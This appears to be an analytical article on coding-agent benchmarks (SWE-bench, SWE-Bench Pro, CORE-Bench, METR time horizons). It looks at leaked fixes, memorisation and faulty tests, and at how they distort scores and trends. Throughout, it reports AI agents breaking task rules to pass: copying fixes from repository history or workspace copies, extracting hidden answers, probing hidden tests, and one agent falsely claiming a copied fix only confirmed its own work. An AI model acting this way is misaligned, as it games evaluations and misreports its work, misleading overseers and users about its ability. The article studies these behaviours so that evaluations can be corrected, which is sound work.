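| Open environment | 80% | 52% |
| Sealed environment | 66% | 48% |

1. On the old tasks, sealing the environment lowers the score by 14 points. This includes the fixes that the agent can no longer find and any honest help, such as online documentation, that the seal also removed.
2. On the new tasks, sealing lowers the score by 4 points. There is no fix to find, so this is the value of the honest help alone.
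3. If honest help is worth the same on both kinds of task, retrieval inflated the old score by 14 − 4 = 10 points.
4. In the sealed environment, the agent scores 18 points higher on the old tasks than on the new ones. Retrieval cannot explain this, but recall can, and so can a difference in difficulty.
5. Suppose programmers who have seen none of the tasks solve 11 points fewer of the new ones. If the agent finds the new tasks harder by the same amount, the other 7 points come from recall.

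The inflation is therefore 17 points, and a fair score on the old tasks would be 63%. Comparing only 80% with 48% would put the inflation at 32 points.

The fifth step is the hardest to carry out. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that a newer benchmark also has different tasks, so a lower score on it does not by itself show memorisation. Using people to measure difficulty is expensive, and the tasks they find hard may not be the ones agents find hard. With 200 tasks in each set, chance could also move the 18-point difference by almost 10 points either way, which is more than the estimate for recall.

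The sealed re-runs by Cursor and by Gupta and colleagues fill the two cells for old tasks. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) reports a particularly high score in an open environment. With unrestricted web access, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the Claude Code scaffold solved 93.3% of 344 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and often found the original fixes. *MemDev-Bench* then instructed the agent not to search for solutions. It lists 133 of the 344 tasks as failing in at least two runs, which is too many for a pass rate of 93%.

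### Disguising the old tasks

Chen and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal difficulty by changing how the old tasks look. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files, functions and classes, reordered definitions and rewrote some code without changing its behaviour. "QuerySet", a well-known Django class, might become "LedgerSuite". The bug stays the same, but the agent can't rely as much on names it remembers.

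With all the changes applied, scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 8.4 for GPT-5.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5.4-mini. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell by 14.4 points, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall. Most of the drop came from the new names.

To check that the disguise did not itself make the tasks harder, they also applied it to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model's score stayed at 17.27% (19 tasks). This is weaker support than it appears, because the model had lost about a quarter of its passes on the old tasks, and a similar loss here would be only four or five tasks, which chance could hide.

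Losing remembered fixes explains only part of the fall in scores. In one Django task, the agent needed 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, but submitted the same patch both times. With the new names, it could no longer use its knowledge of where things are in Django, which could be enough to make it fail other tasks.

In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the tasks a model had seen in training. They counted a task as seen if the model could complete rare pieces of the project's code, which suggests that the project was in its training data, and if the fix was still present in the project at the model's training cutoff. They did not rely on comparing the model's patch with the reference patch, because a model can arrive at the same fix independently, or remember a fix and write it differently.

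When Wu and colleagues removed the tasks that met both conditions, the ten best submissions' pass rates on medium-difficulty tasks fell by more than a fifth. The effect shrank from 40% for models from 2023 to 5% for models from 2025, which Wu and colleagues attribute to newer models being better at solving unfamiliar problems. Stronger models also lost fewer of their copied passes in the sealed re-runs. But the remaining tasks are often ones whose fix the project later deleted or rewrote, and they may differ in difficulty from the removed ones.

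There is also some evidence against a large effect. *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did at least as well on compiler bugs fixed after the models' release as on older ones, and suggests that compiler bugs may be too difficult for leaked data to help much. However, the comparison included few of the newer bugs, and experts rejected every passing patch from one of the two scaffolds, so it provides little evidence about correct solutions.

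### When memory guides the search

Recall can also lead to retrieval. A model that partly remembers a fix can search for it, as GLM-5.3-Flash did in Gui's experiment when it remembered an FFmpeg fix and tried to download it. With a network connection, it would probably have found the fix, and an auditor would have recorded retrieval even though recall had prompted the search. Recognising the type of task can also prompt a search, as it did for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in the same experiment.

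The drop in score on a sealed re-run reflects both the leak and the model's memory from training. A model that has memorized that a feature arrived in Django 4.1 can download the right release directly, so an open environment helps it more than it helps a model that has to search for the release.

In the invented example, suppose the agent could pass 8 of the 200 old tasks either by looking up the fix or by remembering it. The agent would still pass these tasks in a sealed environment, so they count towards the 7 points for recall. If the evaluator could instead erase the model's memory and leave the environment open, the same 8 passes would count as retrieval. The total inflation is 17 points in both cases, but the split between the two causes depends on which one the evaluator removes first.

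### Endor Labs' count

Endor Labs, which sells software-security products, tried to distinguish copying from remembering in individual runs. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes the company's review of the Agent Security League, a leaderboard that grades agents' patches with security tests and with functional tests, which check that the software works. The instructions prohibited agents from searching the repository history or the web for the fix, or recovering an existing fix in any other way.

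The review confirmed 182 cases of what the company calls cheating. It classified 137 as recall from training and 6 as workspace leakage, in which the agent found a corrected copy of the code inside its environment. In most of the others, the agent searched the repository history or the web.

In a case of workspace leakage, Claude Opus 4.8 had to repair Mako, a Python library that generates text from templates. A corrected version of Mako was installed in a folder used for testing. The agent displayed the corrected function and copied it character for character. It wrote that this only confirmed what it had already worked out, but the trajectory contains no earlier draft.

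To identify recall, Compagna looked for details that a model is unlikely to invent independently: long comments identical to those in the human fix, unusual wording, spelling mistakes, and official vulnerability identifiers that the task never mentioned. In one run, the model's patch for Plone, a content-management system, repeated two lines of explanation and the lists of permitted and forbidden file types from the published fix.

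*SaltBench* (2026) describes the order of events as another sign. On two SWE-bench Verified tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote lines of the human fix before opening any file that could have shown them, so it must have remembered or guessed them. It failed both tasks after reaching its action limit, so remembering part of a fix doesn't guarantee a pass.

Both methods detect recall only when the model closely reproduces the original text. They miss cases where a model remembers the idea of a fix and writes its own version, so the actual number of recall cases may be higher than 137.

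The review lowered the functional score of Claude Opus 4.8 from 80.7% to 73.7% in the Claude Code scaffold, and from 84.9% to 75.4% in Cursor. These drops may overstate the inflation because the review rejected every flagged pass. The security scores are harder to interpret because Endor Labs changed how it graded the security tests at the same time. Endor Labs sells security products, so Compagna's main conclusion, that agents write working code that is often insecure, suits the company. But that conclusion does not depend on the split between recall and leakage, and the company had no obvious reason to favour either.

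### Whether remembering counts as cheating

Compagna concedes that using remembered knowledge is not necessarily wrong in ordinary engineering, since people do it too, but counts it as cheating here because the instructions required the agent to work out its own solution. That rule is difficult to follow. An agent can avoid opening a web page, but it may have no reliable way to tell whether a fix it produces is one it has seen before.

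Gui counts recall as honest work because the knowledge is already in the model when the run begins. His study is about how agents behave, and a model that writes down what it knows has not searched for a hidden answer. OpenAI compares the models to students who have seen the questions and answers before an exam, and does not accuse them of misconduct either. This prior exposure was part of its reason for dropping SWE-bench Verified.

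These positions are compatible, because one concerns the agent's conduct and the other concerns what its score means. A model can act honestly when it submits a passing patch that it remembers, but the pass is not evidence of how it would handle a bug that nobody has fixed yet. The pass is some evidence that the model would be useful to a company that runs an old version of Django and wants a fix that the project published years ago. An agent that looks up the fix would be useful there too, though, so the same argument would excuse retrieval.

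Anthropic kept reporting SWE-bench scores but screened the tasks for signs of memorisation. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a paper on another coding benchmark, says the company left the flagged tasks out of its main scores for Claude Opus 4.7. However, the footnote quoted in the blog post *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* says only that Opus 4.7's lead over Opus 4.6 holds without those tasks. According to the post, Anthropic's main score of 64.3% still included them. A stable lead helps compare two models from the same company, but it does not show how inflated either score is, because both models may have memorised the same fixes.

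New tasks would settle more, but only until developers train the next models on them. Even before that, they may closely resemble tasks a model has already seen. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) uses the term "distributional contamination" for tasks that are new but follow a pattern so common in the training data that the model can skip the reasoning they were meant to test. This inflates scores on a benchmark presented as a measure of reasoning, but not on one meant only to predict how many routine bugs an agent will fix, because handling common patterns is the skill that benchmark measures.

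## Flaws that lower scores, and whether they cancel the inflation

GPT-5.2 remembered Django's "edit_only" parameter and passed a test that would probably have rejected a correct fix from a model that didn't remember it. Tests like this lower the scores of agents that work out their own fixes, so an evaluator who removes only the false passes can end up with a score that is too low.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

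OpenAI audited the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they reported. OpenAI concluded that at least 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the best model or a person.

In 49 of the tasks, the tests require one particular implementation. One of these tasks is to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes, read Python's type hints. The tests import get_annotation, a function that the human developer wrote but the bug report doesn't mention. If an agent solves the problem without a function of that name, the test file doesn't load.

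In another 26 tasks, the tests check behaviour that the description leaves out. One of these tasks comes from a SymPy pull request that fixed three bugs in a function for modular arithmetic. The tests cover all three bugs, but the task description covers only one. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had various other faults.

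The BenchJack paper reverses OpenAI's finding. Wang and colleagues write in the introduction that over half of the audited tasks had tests that incorrect solutions could pass, but OpenAI found tests that reject correct solutions. Anyone who relies on the paper's version will count these tasks as a source of inflation, although the flawed tests lower scores.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that gave o3 trouble. The audit does suggest a limit of 83.6% on honest scores, the most an agent could reach if it failed all 82 faulty tasks. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. An agent could exceed the limit by guessing the function names that tests require, and a model that remembers the fixes wouldn't have to guess. GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score. A model that solved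 the same bugs in its own way might have earned none of those points.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) describes a similar review of SWE-Bench Pro, which the company had recommended as the replacement. An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI then had these tasks judged in two ways:

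- Agents running on Codex inspected each repository and ran its tests, several times per task, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. In one of its examples, the agent must write the entries of a book's table of contents as text. The instructions show one space before the first dividing mark, but the hidden tests require two, so an agent that follows the instructions exactly fails.

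Some of the tasks labeled "broken" have faults that raise scores, while others have faults that lower them. The agents and the researcher classified about 30 tasks (4.1% of the benchmark) as having low-coverage tests, which let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers classified about 69 (9.4%) this way. That leaves 170 tasks by the first count and 180 by the second with faults that mainly risk failing correct solutions.

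The top system must have passed at least 26 of those 170 tasks. It passed 587 of the public tasks (80.3%), but an honest agent could have passed at most 561 if all 170 had reliably rejected honest solutions. The system may have guessed what the tests required, or copied or remembered the fix, and the reviewers may also have judged some tasks too harshly.

### The defect counts for SWE-Bench Pro V2

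Dan and colleagues sorted the 480 tasks they repaired or discarded by the main fault they found in each.

| Main fault | Likely effect | Repaired | Discarded | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grading set-up or container decides the result | Correct work fails | 228 | 19 | 247 |
| Tests require something the instructions never state | Correct work fails | 119 | 22 | 141 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | Correct work fails | 10 | 5 | 15 |
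| Tests leave part of the change unchecked | Passing is easier | 1 | 33 | 34 |
| Instructions give away part of the solution or tests | Passing is easier | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Miscellaneous | Unclear | 15 | 6 | 21 |

Faults that can fail correct work affect 403 tasks, and faults that make passing easier affect 56. This seven-to-one ratio is a poor guide to the effect on scores, because the table counts faulty tasks, and a fault affects a score only when it changes the result of a run.

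Many of these faults may never have lowered a score. In 223 of the 247 tasks in the top row, the only task-specific change was to the files that control grading, for example to stop the grader running unrelated tests. These changes prevent crashes and timeouts that may have affected few runs. Without these tasks, the count is 180 to 56.

The table also leaves out the largest known source of inflation, because it covers only changes specific to a task, while the team removed later commits and blocked the network for all tasks at once. When researchers count changed grades, they can find more inflated scores than lowered ones. Dan and colleagues cite a separate repair of SWE-Bench Pro in which, with the leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and only 15 failures became passes.

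Most of the people who wrote the V2 paper work for Scale AI, which owns SWE-Bench Pro, and the rest work for Reflection AI. An owner may prefer to find that its benchmark was unfairly hard rather than easy to cheat on. But OpenAI does not own the benchmark, and its reviewers also found more tasks that could cause correct solutions to fail than tasks that are too lenient.

### Reading only failures or only passes

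Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks. The grader wrongly rejects six of its solutions and wrongly accepts six of its failed attempts, so its score is still 60%.

An auditor who reads only the 40 failing runs will find the six unfair rejections and raise the score from 60% to 66%, while one who reads only the 60 passing runs will find the six undeserved passes and lower it to 54%. Both corrected scores are wrong, because fixing all twelve errors leaves the score at 60%.

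OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified examined tasks that o3 struggled with, so it would usually catch a test that rejects most correct solutions but miss one that accepts nearly anything, because o3 would pass it every time. One of the two agent-based audits behind SWE-Bench Pro V2 had the same limit. Four combinations of model and scaffold attempted every task, and a language model judged whether the agent or the task caused each failure.

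The SWE-ABS study measured inflation by testing only patches that had passed. Its new tests lowered scores on SWE-bench Verified by 14.6 points on average. Correcting the 82 faulty tasks could raise a score by at most 16.4 points. The difference between the two figures is not the net error, because the leading agents had probably passed some of the 82 tasks already.

Audits of the same benchmark can differ on which flaw is more common. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited a random sample of 100 tasks and mostly found lenient tests. OpenAI's filter, which also used models' failed attempts, mostly found unfair tests and instructions.

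A single fault can also cause both errors. In a flipt task from the random sample, the original developers had made the condition "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and their tests expected the wrong result. A correct solution therefore fails, and one that repeats the developers' mistake passes.

### Where the two errors cancel

The formula for the error of a language-model judge also works for any other grader, and it shows when the two kinds of error cancel. With s for the true solve rate, f for the false-pass rate and m for the false-fail rate, it reads:

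net error = (1 − s)f − sm

The error is zero when (1 − s)f equals sm, which happens at s = f/(f + m). With f = 0.15 and m = 0.10, this is 0.6, as in the example of the 100 tasks. The same grader gives different errors for weaker and stronger agents:

| True solve rate | Undeserved passes, in points | Unfair rejections, in points | Reported score | Net error, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
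| 30% | 10.5 | 3 | 37.5% | +7.5 |
| 60% | 6 | 6 | 60% | 0 |
| 80% | 3 | 8 | 75% | −5 |

A benchmark can therefore overstate the ability of the first agents tested on it and understate the ability of later ones, even if the tasks stay the same.

Applying the formula requires both error rates from the same runs, which few audits provide. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026) describes one such audit by Datacurve, a startup that had just released a rival benchmark, DeepSWE. Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. According to this judge, the benchmark's grader accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time.

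The 8.5% (wrong solutions accepted) and the 24% (correct solutions rejected) must both be shares of all runs, because VentureBeat gives an overall error rate of 32%, about the sum of the two. If they were shares of the wrong solutions and the correct solutions respectively, the overall rate would lie between 8.5% and 24%. If both are shares of all runs, the grading errors made the average score 15.5 points too low.

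That estimate depends on the judge, since a lenient one would overestimate unfair rejections and miss some undeserved passes. The sample also has only 30 tasks, however many runs Datacurve made on each, and the company benefits if SWE-Bench Pro looks unreliable. Still, the result agrees with OpenAI's on which kind of grading error is more common.

### Why the false-pass rate isn't fixed

The table assumes that f depends only on the grader. This is reasonable for an agent that just submits its best attempt, because the weakness of the tests then determines how many incorrect attempts pass. If an agent searches for shortcuts, f also depends on the agent.

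For example, suppose an agent solves 60% of tasks. If it also passes 15% of the tasks it can't solve (f = 0.15) and is wrongly failed on 10% of the tasks it does solve (m = 0.10), the errors cancel. If it then starts looking up fixes and passes 40% of the tasks it can't solve, its score is 10 points too high (0.4 × 0.40 − 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.10). At these new rates, the errors would cancel only for an agent that solves 80% of tasks.

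In Datacurve's sample, the rate of copying depended strongly on the model family. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 each took the fix from the repository's history in more than 12% of their runs. These copied fixes accounted for about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. Gemini models copied in about 1% of runs, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. The value of f for SWE-Bench Pro therefore depends on the model.

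Copying also lowers m, because a test that requires an arbitrary function name rejects an agent's own correct solution but accepts a copy of the human fix. This makes the results of sealed re-runs harder to interpret. When Cursor closed the leaks, Claude Opus 4.8 lost about 103 passes on SWE-Bench Pro, but in some of these tasks it may have written a correct fix that an unfair test rejected.

If the tasks whose fixes Opus 4.8 had copied were unfair as often as OpenAI found the rest of the benchmark to be, about 93 of the 401 would have tests or instructions that could make correct work fail. The model would probably have passed some of these with its own fix, but the 14-point fall could still include a considerable number of correct solutions marked as failures. The inflation may therefore be smaller than 14 points. Measuring it would require running Opus 4.8 on the repaired tasks of SWE-Bench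 Pro V2, but Dan and colleagues did not include that model.

The false-fail rate can also depend on the agent. In one flipt task, a correct solution has to update a settings file that the project's tests also use. The old grader couldn't add the hidden tests if the agent had edited that file, so it failed agents that did the job thoroughly. Faults of this kind caused a total of 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 to be wrongly failed on the old version of SWE-Bench Pro.

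### Rankings can still be wrong

Even if the errors in several agents' scores average to zero, the ranking can still be wrong. Suppose agent A solves 70 of 100 tasks honestly, but unfair tests reject ten of its solutions, so it scores 60. Agent B can solve only 60 tasks, but it copies the human fix wherever a test is unfair and also on ten tasks it can't solve, so it scores 70. The average score is 65, which is correct, but the weaker agent ranks first.

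If the net error were zero for every agent, the ranking would be correct, but with f and m fixed, that is possible only for agents with the same true solve rate. Even then, individual results would be wrong. In the 100-task example, the total is correct but 12 verdicts are wrong, and they would mislead someone who wants to know which kinds of bug the agent can fix.

Rankings do change when evaluators correct errors or replace a benchmark. Yu and colleagues found that the leading agent on SWE-bench Verified dropped to fifth place under stricter tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding agent index in June 2026 because some models had copied fixes. Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus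 4.8, which had 73.

GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests it took. We would expect this if the benchmark rewarded copying and penalised agents that wrote their own fixes. But DeepSWE has different tasks that require about five times as much code, so the ranking could have changed even if both benchmarks had graded perfectly.

### CORE-Bench

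CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. At its hardest level, the agent must get the code running by itself, without an installation script, and answer questions about the output. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025), a post by the team that runs the leaderboard, gives the clearest example of a score that was too low.

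Nicholas Carlini had run Claude Opus 4.5 in the Claude Code scaffold and reported a much better result and several grading errors. The agent passed 35 of 45 tasks (78%), compared with 42% in the team's own scaffold. The team then checked the agent's failures by hand, marked eight answers as correct, and removed one task because its dataset was no longer online, which raised the score to 95%.

Most of the errors came from a rule meant to be tolerant. The team had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within the range those runs predicted. When all three runs gave the same number, the range shrank to that number, so the grader rejected answers with a tiny rounding difference. Other questions had more than one reasonable reading. Opus 4.5 also often used a valid method that the team hadn't expected.

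The corrected figure is 95.5%, or 42 of 44 tasks. Eight of the ten original failures became passes and two remained failures, so the removed task must have been one of the agent's original passes. The team calls that task impossible to reproduce. The agent must have got its answer some other way, so the correction probably removed one false pass along with the eight false fails.

The public *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard shows a hand-corrected score (95.5%) only for this entry. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is second, with an automatic score of 62.2% that the same grading errors may have lowered. Comparing 95.5% with 62.2% would therefore probably exaggerate the gap between the two models. The automatic scores, 77.8% and 62.2%, at least came from the same grader.

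These faults mattered less when the benchmark was new. The best agents then solved about 20% of the tasks, and many runs failed because the agent couldn't install the right software. Those runs produced no correct answers for the grader to reject.

The later study *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) looked for errors in both directions. A language model flagged suspicious runs, and the researchers checked the flags and all the failed tasks by hand. They examined failed runs for correct answers, and passing runs for agents that had not reproduced the paper or had made the wrong calculation. In all runs, they looked for answers that the agent could have taken from files already in the project.

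They found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks. One question asked for the highest value on a chart's axis, but the stored answer was the lowest. Twenty tasks allowed a shortcut, and four of these also had errors. In one, the agent had to give the label of the blue line in a plot, which it could guess from the order in which the plotting software assigns colours. The researchers accepted it when an agent ran only the part of the code needed for the answer, as long as its calculation was correct.

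Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added ten, which left a corrected benchmark of 39 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code scored 89.7% on it, below its hand-corrected score of 95.5% but well above its original 77.8%. This would be expected if the automatic grader had understated the model's ability, even after allowing for shortcuts. The result does not measure the net error, because the tasks are different and the 95% confidence interval runs from 76.4% to 95.9%.

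### Repaired scores on SWE-Bench Pro V2

The 11 systems that Dan and colleagues tested passed between 87.2% and 99.4% of the repaired tasks, with the leaks closed and grading done in a clean container. Claude Opus 5 failed four of 642. Closing the leaks should have lowered scores if the old tasks had been sound, so the near-perfect results suggest that faulty tasks had been causing strong agents to fail.

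One repaired task comes from vuls, a program that scans computers for security problems. The agent has to list the applications installed on a Mac. If it can't read an application's name, it should use the name of the application's folder. The folder in the test is called "Sample.app" and the test expects "Sample", but the old instructions didn't say to remove ".app". No tested combination of model and scaffold had passed the old version, but all five systems compared in this example passed once the instructions mentioned removing it.

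Dan and colleagues followed 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Every combination had failed 18 of them before the repair, and all the frontier systems now solve 15, which are worth about two points on the old benchmark. Correcting the grader would add more. The 44 runs lost to edited test files are worth about three points per model, if Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 each attempted every task once.

It is unclear how much of the 99.4% reflects corrected errors, because the paper doesn't give the same systems' overall scores on the old version. Removing 89 tasks also raises the percentage. If Opus 5 had failed every one of them, its 638 passes would be 87.3% of the original 731 tasks. The repaired instructions may also give more help than fairness requires, since the team added implementation details to some instructions that had no fault. The fixes were public before the developers trained these models,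 so some passes may still come from answers remembered from training.

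## What the audits change in capability trends

People who forecast AI progress care more about how fast scores rise from one model to the next than about any single score. Inflated scores make that rise look too fast only if the newer model's score is inflated by more than the older model's.

### When an error bends the line

The gain between two models on a benchmark combines real improvement with any change in the error:

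reported gain = true gain + (newer model's error − older model's error)

If the scores of an older and a newer model are both 10 points too high, the trend line between them is 10 points too high but has the right slope. If the older score is 2 points too high and the newer one is 12 points too high, the line is too steep, because 10 points of the gain are false. If the newer score is inflated less than the older one, the line is too flat and may even fall while the models improve.

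When weak or unfair tests have the same error rates for every model, benchmark scores understate improvement. If a fraction f of wrong solutions pass and a fraction m of correct solutions fail, the measured gain is 1 − f − m times the true gain. With f = 0.15 and m = 0.10, the measured gain is three-quarters of the true gain.

The trend line becomes too steep only if the error rates change from one model to the next. Copying can cause this because how often it happens depends on the agent as well as the benchmark.

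### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8

Cursor's sealed re-runs cover three successive versions of Claude Opus on SWE-bench Multilingual. At maximum effort, they scored as follows:

| Model | Usual harness | Strict harness | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the score rises 14.8 points in the usual harness but only 6.0 points in the strict one, where the agent cannot look up the fix. About 60% of the apparent progress therefore disappears under the strict harness.

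The 60% is uncertain because it depends on four scores that each vary by chance. If each has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 8.9 points that disappeared could be from about 3 to 15. At high effort instead of maximum, the gain shrinks less, from 7.0 points to 4.0.

The result also depends on Opus 4.6's Multilingual score having been almost free of inflation. Gupta and colleagues measured a fall of 6.9 points for that model on SWE-Bench Pro. If its Multilingual score had been inflated by a similar amount, much less of the later gain would be false.

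Jain notes that the gap did not grow in the same way for OpenAI's models. At the highest effort setting tested, it was 3.8 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.4 for GPT-5.5, so sealing the environment hardly changes the trend between them. Comparisons between companies do change. Opus 4.6 was 2.7 points behind GPT-5.4 in the usual harness and 0.9 points ahead in the strict one, although chance could account for a difference that small.

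### Copying rose, then fell

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) tracked shortcut use over more model releases, auditing 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. A program searched each run for warning signs, such as commands that read the repository history. One language model then judged the run, another tried to refute its verdict, and a third settled disagreements. The auditors counted a violation only if the agent had knowingly used a shortcut that affected its grade.

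On the original SWE-Bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with a violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share then dropped to 11% for Claude Fable 5.1 and to zero for GPT-6 Astra.

These percentages show how common shortcuts were, not how much they inflated scores, and Luo and colleagues call the comparison descriptive. The runs came from existing evaluations with different network access. A task counted as a violation if any attempt at it contained one, so a model with more attempts had more chances to be counted. Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs. The judges matched them on all 31 runs where the researchers agreed with each other, but this doesn't test the judges on the harder cases.

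The drop could make newer models look worse. Fable 5.1 passed only 36 of the 49 tasks in the comparison that Fable 5 had passed. Any model might do worse on tasks chosen because another model had passed them. But Fable 5 had a violation on 12 of the 13 tasks that Fable 5.1 failed, when nine or ten would be expected if those 13 were a random selection from the 49.

Counting only passes without a violation reverses the comparison and leaves 13 for Fable 5 and 32 for Fable 5.1. This count exaggerates the improvement, because Fable 5 could probably have solved some of the other 36 tasks without a violation. Still, a company that trains a model to stop copying may have to report a lower score for it.

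On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where most tasks don't come from published fixes, the violation rate was lower but also rose, from 1% for GPT-5.5 to 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Maintainers review the passing patches

Stricter graders can change a trend too. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the SWE-bench Verified tests with the judgement of four active maintainers of the benchmark's projects, two from scikit-learn and one each from pytest and the documentation tool Sphinx. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks.

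The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub, as they would any proposed change. They could accept it or request changes, and had to give the main reason for any rejection. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written the patch. It helped the agents by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests and by removing leftover debugging files.

METR also included 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had once accepted, but the maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval gets an adjusted score of 50%.

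Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24.2 points lower than the test scores, compared with 34.9 points lower without it. Together, the two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, and that maintainers would have approved a patch on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

A patch that a maintainer would not merge isn't necessarily wrong. Maintainers rejected patches for verbose code and for not following the project's conventions, as well as for bugs and damage to other parts of the program. Only a patch that leaves the bug in place or breaks something else is a false pass. The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human fixes, but on average they rated these fixes as 90% of the way to being acceptable.

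METR does not claim that the agents cannot write acceptable patches. The agents had one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and revises the code, and METR expects better prompting to solve many of the quality problems. The reviews were also not fully realistic, because the issues were old and the maintainers could not run the projects' automatic checks. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human fixes. The study covers three of the benchmark's 12 projects and no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

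The evidence on the trend is weaker. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points, so the difference could be zero. When METR includes only models that led the field at release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The maintainers' scores rose more than 20 points a year more slowly for Sphinx and pytest, but 12 points a year faster for scikit-learn.

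METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, which may also make the trend in their approval rates too flat. To check this assumption, METR had maintainers review 31 such patches for 27 tasks, and they accepted a patch for only one task. But the sample was small and not random, and OpenAI's audit found 82 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with faults that can cause correct work to fail. If these faults cause more correct patches from stronger models to fail, the study understates those models' approval rates the most.

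Maintainers can't correct for copying either. They would probably approve a copied human fix about as often as the original.

METR also converted both sets of scores into time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person takes to do a task that the model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing.

| Model | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
| --- | --- | --- |
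| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Most of the benchmark's tasks are short and similar in length, so these estimates are unstable. METR considers the overstatement well supported but draws no conclusion about how fast time horizons grow.

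Even a large overstatement matters less for a forecast if it stays constant. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Joel Becker, one of the study's researchers, thinks gaps of two to ten times close quickly when capabilities double every three to six months. Going from 8 to 50 minutes takes about 2.6 doublings, or 8 to 16 months at that pace. But the ratios in the table range from 2 to about 20, so we can't conclude from the study that the overstatement is constant.

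### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's main time-horizon series uses its own collection of more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on how cheating is treated. METR (2026) evaluated the model in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in its standard scaffold. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests.

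| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates differ so much because METR fits a curve of success rate against task length and finds the length at which it crosses 50%. For a strong model, only the longest tasks show where the curve falls, and discarding the cheating runs left several of those tasks with no data. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

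METR normally counts cheating as failure. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent attempts each task six times. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers check those runs and change scores where necessary before METR calculates the time horizon. The published series should therefore contain far fewer false passes than a leaderboard where nobody checks the successes.

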